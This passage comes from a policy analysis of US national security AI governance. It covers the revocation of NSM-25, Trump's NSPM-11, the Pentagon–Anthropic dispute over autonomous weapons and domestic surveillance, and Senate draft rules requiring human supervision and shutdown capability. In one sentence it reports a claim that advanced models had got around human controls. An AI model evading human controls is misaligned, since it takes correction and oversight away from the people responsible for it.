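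Allies might exert some pressure even if Congress did nothing. Deeks had in mind NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Allied governments can see some of what the US government keeps from its own public, and they can withhold cooperation if their lawyers have concerns about an American system. Because the president does not direct them, they are a more independent check than any internal board. But they would be protecting their own interests, and an American wrongly flagged by a domestic tool could expect little help from them.

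### Review by other agencies

Deeks's second remedy was an interagency process for reviewing high-risk AI tools, which she wanted the executive to set up whether or not Congress passed a statute. She modeled it on the procedures that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. The cyber procedures are hard to assess from outside. According to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, the public saw Obama's October 2012 directive on the subject only after Edward Snowden leaked it the following June.

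More is known about targeted killing. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) covered strikes and captures outside active war zones. The department proposing a target first decided whether the person was a lawful target. Senior officials from several agencies then discussed the case and submitted their agency heads' positions. If all the heads agreed, the head of the proposing agency could approve the strike after the president had seen a message about it. Utah Public Radio (2016) reported that the president had to decide if the target was American, or if the heads disagreed and the proposing agency still wanted to go ahead. A single department's objection could therefore send a case to the president, but nothing in the 2024 framework gave a department that power over another's AI.

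Under Trump, the White House (2017) replaced the rules. In October 2022 Biden issued new ones, which required the president's approval before the government added a suspected terrorist to its target list, according to Associated Press' *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use* (2022). Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025, ten days after returning to office, and restored his first-term rules.

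Hegseth then gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and reduced central control over airstrikes and raids. Military leaders had complained that White House involvement made them too slow to hit targets that might soon move, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

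The complaint about speed is weaker against Deeks's proposal because officials would review an AI tool before an agency started using it. A commander with minutes to act would not have to wait for them. But agencies would adopt AI tools more slowly, and officials might have to review a tool again as its software changed.

Interagency review would answer Deeks's objection that each agency judges its own systems, but it would still be executive self-regulation. A bigger problem is that such rules are short-lived. Three times in eight years, a president replaced the rules on whom the government may kill, and there is little reason to expect rules on AI to last longer.

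One related duty survived these changes because Congress had put it in a statute. The president must report changes in the legal and policy rules on the use of force, and Deeks listed this requirement among her models for a law on AI. Biden's White House (2022) used such a report to notify Congress of his new rules. Trump's administration disclosed their repeal in the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), in two sentences that named the restored rules but did not describe what they allowed.

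## January 2025 to December 2026: survival, rescission and replacement

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind NSM-25, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told senior officials to review the policies that agencies had made under the revoked order. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the second order as an instruction to end every Biden measure that regulated advanced AI models. But revoking Executive Order 14110 did not cancel NSM-25, which stayed formally in force for another 16 months.

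### Sixteen months in force

In January 2025 Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory tasks in NSM-25 and tried to predict which would last. He thought Trump would first remove the provisions on bias and discrimination. He also expected changes to M-24-10, the civilian rules from which the 2024 framework had borrowed a list of sensitive uses. In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, which left the status of the borrowed list uncertain.

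Little is known publicly about whether security agencies followed the rules in this period. They had to begin applying the safeguards by 22 April 2025, but the inventories, evaluations and waiver notices that would show whether they did stayed inside the executive branch.

Military operations in early 2026 show why this matters. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was reportedly part of the January operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In the war with Iran, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

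These reports do not establish that AI had any part in choosing the school. But if officers used the model's output as a principal basis for choosing targets, the framework required a written risk assessment and realistic tests beforehand. The public cannot tell whether the Defense Department met these requirements, waived them or decided that the use was not high-impact.

### The dispute with Anthropic

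In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Hegseth told the department on 9 January 2026 to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was reportedly willing to loosen its terms but would not give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

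On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service describes the appeals court's ruling as undoing the injunction. The dispute was still in federal court when Klare wrote in September.

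Anthropic had been an unusual outside check. It did not answer to the president, it knew something about how the military used its model, and it could write limits into a contract. It could also go to court, which people harmed by secret programmes can rarely do. But nobody elected Anthropic, and a company can change its terms whenever its commercial interests change, so there is a reasonable case that it should not have been setting rules for the military. In NSPM-11, Trump removed this check without giving Congress or the courts a larger role.

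### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Section 2 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars". "Adoption" requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. "Adaptation" means building on commercial and open-source products from many suppliers. "Assurance" covers testing and security, and requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. "Accountability" bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

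Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which most naturally includes the 2024 framework. The rescission took effect immediately, but agencies had 90 days to write the new governance policy. Section 3(e) directs agencies to revise their own policies after the new guidance appears. That suggests some departmental rules stayed in place in the meantime, although "associated guidance" could include them too. An official deciding in July whether to test a new tool might not have known which rules applied.

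The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calling NSM-25 outdated and blaming it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet gives no example of a safeguard that had delayed a useful system, so it is little help in judging whether the 2024 rules caused too much delay.

| | 2024 rules | NSPM-11, published text |
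|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine entries, some with broad exceptions, including final decisions on immigration status and removing humans from critical nuclear decisions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact safeguards | Written risk assessment, realistic testing, checks for bias, training and monitoring | No high-impact category; general testing for security and functionality, with a governance policy to follow |
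| Waivers | Chief AI Officer could set aside a safeguard for up to a year, renewably, and had to tell the national security adviser within three days | Agency head can spare a company from contract termination for up to a year and must tell two White House advisers within 30 days |
| Internal overseers | Chief AI Officers, AI Governance Boards, and privacy and civil liberties officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
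| Reports to Congress | Waiver details in annual civil liberties reports | None, though reports required by statute continue |

The new list of prohibited uses is shorter and mostly weaker. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds only a reminder, and perhaps a ground for discipline, to existing law. Trump did not define "ideological bias", so its meaning depends on whoever applies it. The two firmest bans of 2024, on immigration decisions and on nuclear weapons, have no equivalent in the published text. The ban on censorship is broader in one respect than the 2024 version, which covered only unlawful suppression of speech.

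NSPM-11 still requires testing, but in a narrower form. Agencies must check that systems are secure, reliable and able to work with one another, but the memorandum does not require them to look for differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. A watchlist tool could therefore pass these tests while wrongly flagging one group far more often than another, unless checks under another law or policy caught the problem.

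Waivers now concern contracts with suppliers rather than safeguards. Under section 3(b) of NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2. An agency can use a waiver to keep such a company when national security requires it, but the agency head must personally report the waiver to the president's science and national security advisers. This is the only new procedure for exceptions, and it protects the government's control over its suppliers without giving Congress a role.

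Trump placed accountability in the chain of command. In the White House account, it runs from the American people through the elected president to the warfighter. Commanders therefore can't excuse themselves by blaming the software, which answers part of Deeks's concern about double unaccountability. But voters seldom learn of secret tools, everyone below the president in the chain takes orders from him, and the published memorandum doesn't mention Congress.

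Shaw predicted the substance of Trump's changes better than their timing. Trump dropped the language on discrimination, kept the drive for computing power and technical talent, and left out Biden's provisions on skilled immigration, which Shaw had been unsure about. He also continued intelligence work on foreign AI but did not name China, as Shaw had thought he might. Shaw suggested that the testing provisions might survive because they placed no compulsory duties on private companies, but also that Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole document and replace parts of it, which was closer to what happened. Shaw had noted that Trump could do this on his first day, but Trump took more than 16 months.

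### Responses to the new memorandum

The privacy group EPIC objected that Trump had removed the prohibited uses, the high-impact category and the minimum safeguards without a comparable replacement. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum cannot remove those protections, and elsewhere Trump requires agencies to respect the Constitution without mentioning citizenship. Still, an official who follows the narrower wording might not check how a tool treats a permanent resident.

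Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable, though for different reasons. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government had to find a way to rely on technology it does not own and cannot easily replace. He reads the memorandum as combining faster adoption with the means to verify that systems work. Biden had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas Trump brings testing inside the security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract.

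That may be an improvement for classified uses, because agencies can test a model against the real task. But although Nguyen includes independent evaluation in the new arrangements, the published text doesn't require anyone outside the development team to evaluate a system. The 2024 framework required such outside evaluation where practicable.

The Anthropic dispute left open whether a company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what surveillance is acceptable. Nguyen thinks Congress should. He wants legislators to put the revised weapons rules, the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into defence and intelligence bills, and to fund independent evaluation. The surveillance ban would have little effect unless Congress also defined which surveillance is unlawful.

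Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the previous update of the autonomous weapons directive, sees more continuity than change. Biden's officials also wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, and Horowitz says experts from both parties have argued for this for years. He is right about the principle, but the 2024 framework attached named officials, deadlines and written assessments to it. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise found that NSPM-11 has strong accountability language but weak enforcement mechanisms.

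Horowitz is mainly concerned with credibility, arguing that the Trump White House has governed as if executive power had no constraints, and that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. This problem would remain even if Trump had copied the 2024 framework word for word. It also applies to some extent to Biden's version, which also depended on officials policing their colleagues.

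Klare reads NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution, citing its testing requirements and surveillance ban. He links the shift partly to evidence that advanced models had got around human controls. His reading seems fair when the memorandum is set against Trump's earlier AI policy. Compared with NSM-25, however, it adds little protection for people whom an agency might wrongly target, and most of its caution concerns unreliable systems and uncooperative suppliers.

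### The policies due in September

Three documents were due by 3 September 2026. The most important for Deeks's argument is the governance policy for AI in national security systems. Trump assigned it to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for these systems. The policy had to include implementation and reporting requirements and match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

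The policy could bring back much of what Trump rescinded. M-25-21 still requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. But the policy's drafters can leave out whatever they consider inappropriate, and Trump did not specify who must receive the reports. The policy does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline.

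The revised Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not appear to be public either. It was still pending in late July, and the existing version remained in place, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions and keeping its basic approach. Trump also ordered an annual review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual review could keep the rules in step with the technology, but it also gives officials a regular opportunity to relax them.

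The third document is a classified annex, which the White House could have issued without telling the public. Trump also asked for a joint strategy on AI risk management and for standard testing methods by 3 October. Agencies must send both to White House officials for review before publishing either.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June asking what the department was considering for the weapons directive, and had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive does not require this. Commanders must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but once they have decided to deploy an autonomous weapon, it may select and attack targets by itself.

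### What Congress has done

Congress had already passed two reporting requirements on autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Trump could not remove either requirement by rescinding NSM-25. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, as of April 2026 Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability.

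In a March 2026 lecture, Deeks predicted that Congress would take only small steps unless a crisis came. Three months later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more ambitious provisions in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill. Liang reports that the text closely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but would also write parts of Directive 3000.09 into law.

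The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The department would have to test systems in realistic conditions and track failures and near misses in a central repository. According to NOTUS, it would also have to share details of its safety testing with Congress and could not use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would restore part of a ban that disappeared with the 2024 framework.

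Another provision would require the department to keep records of the data and logic a system used to select targets. This comes closest to Deeks's duty to give reasons. After a mistaken strike, an investigator could recover what data the system received and what it recommended, though the records might not explain the choice of target.

The draft would keep approval of autonomous weapons inside the Pentagon, while Deeks wanted the president to approve the most dangerous AI tools and notify Congress. It does not define how much human judgment is appropriate. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Because the rules are for the military, they would not apply to a watchlist tool at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence or a surveillance tool at the FBI.

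The House Armed Services Committee's version is weaker. The committee approved its bill on the day Trump signed NSPM-11. The bill would have the Pentagon update its own directive while considering many of the same issues. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the Pentagon's rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by passing a law that requires humans to make decisions about the use of force.

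The bill was still pending on 22 October, when *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged legislators to include strong safeguards in it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of the separate spending bill, still cited the authorisation bill by its Senate number. The authorisation bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

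The Pentagon has meanwhile kept planning for wider use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes, and the Senate committee's draft would create a similar command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Congress must authorise a new unified command, and that officials planned to discuss its powers with legislators by the end of the year. In their memo of 30 November, the officials added that if Congress did not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".
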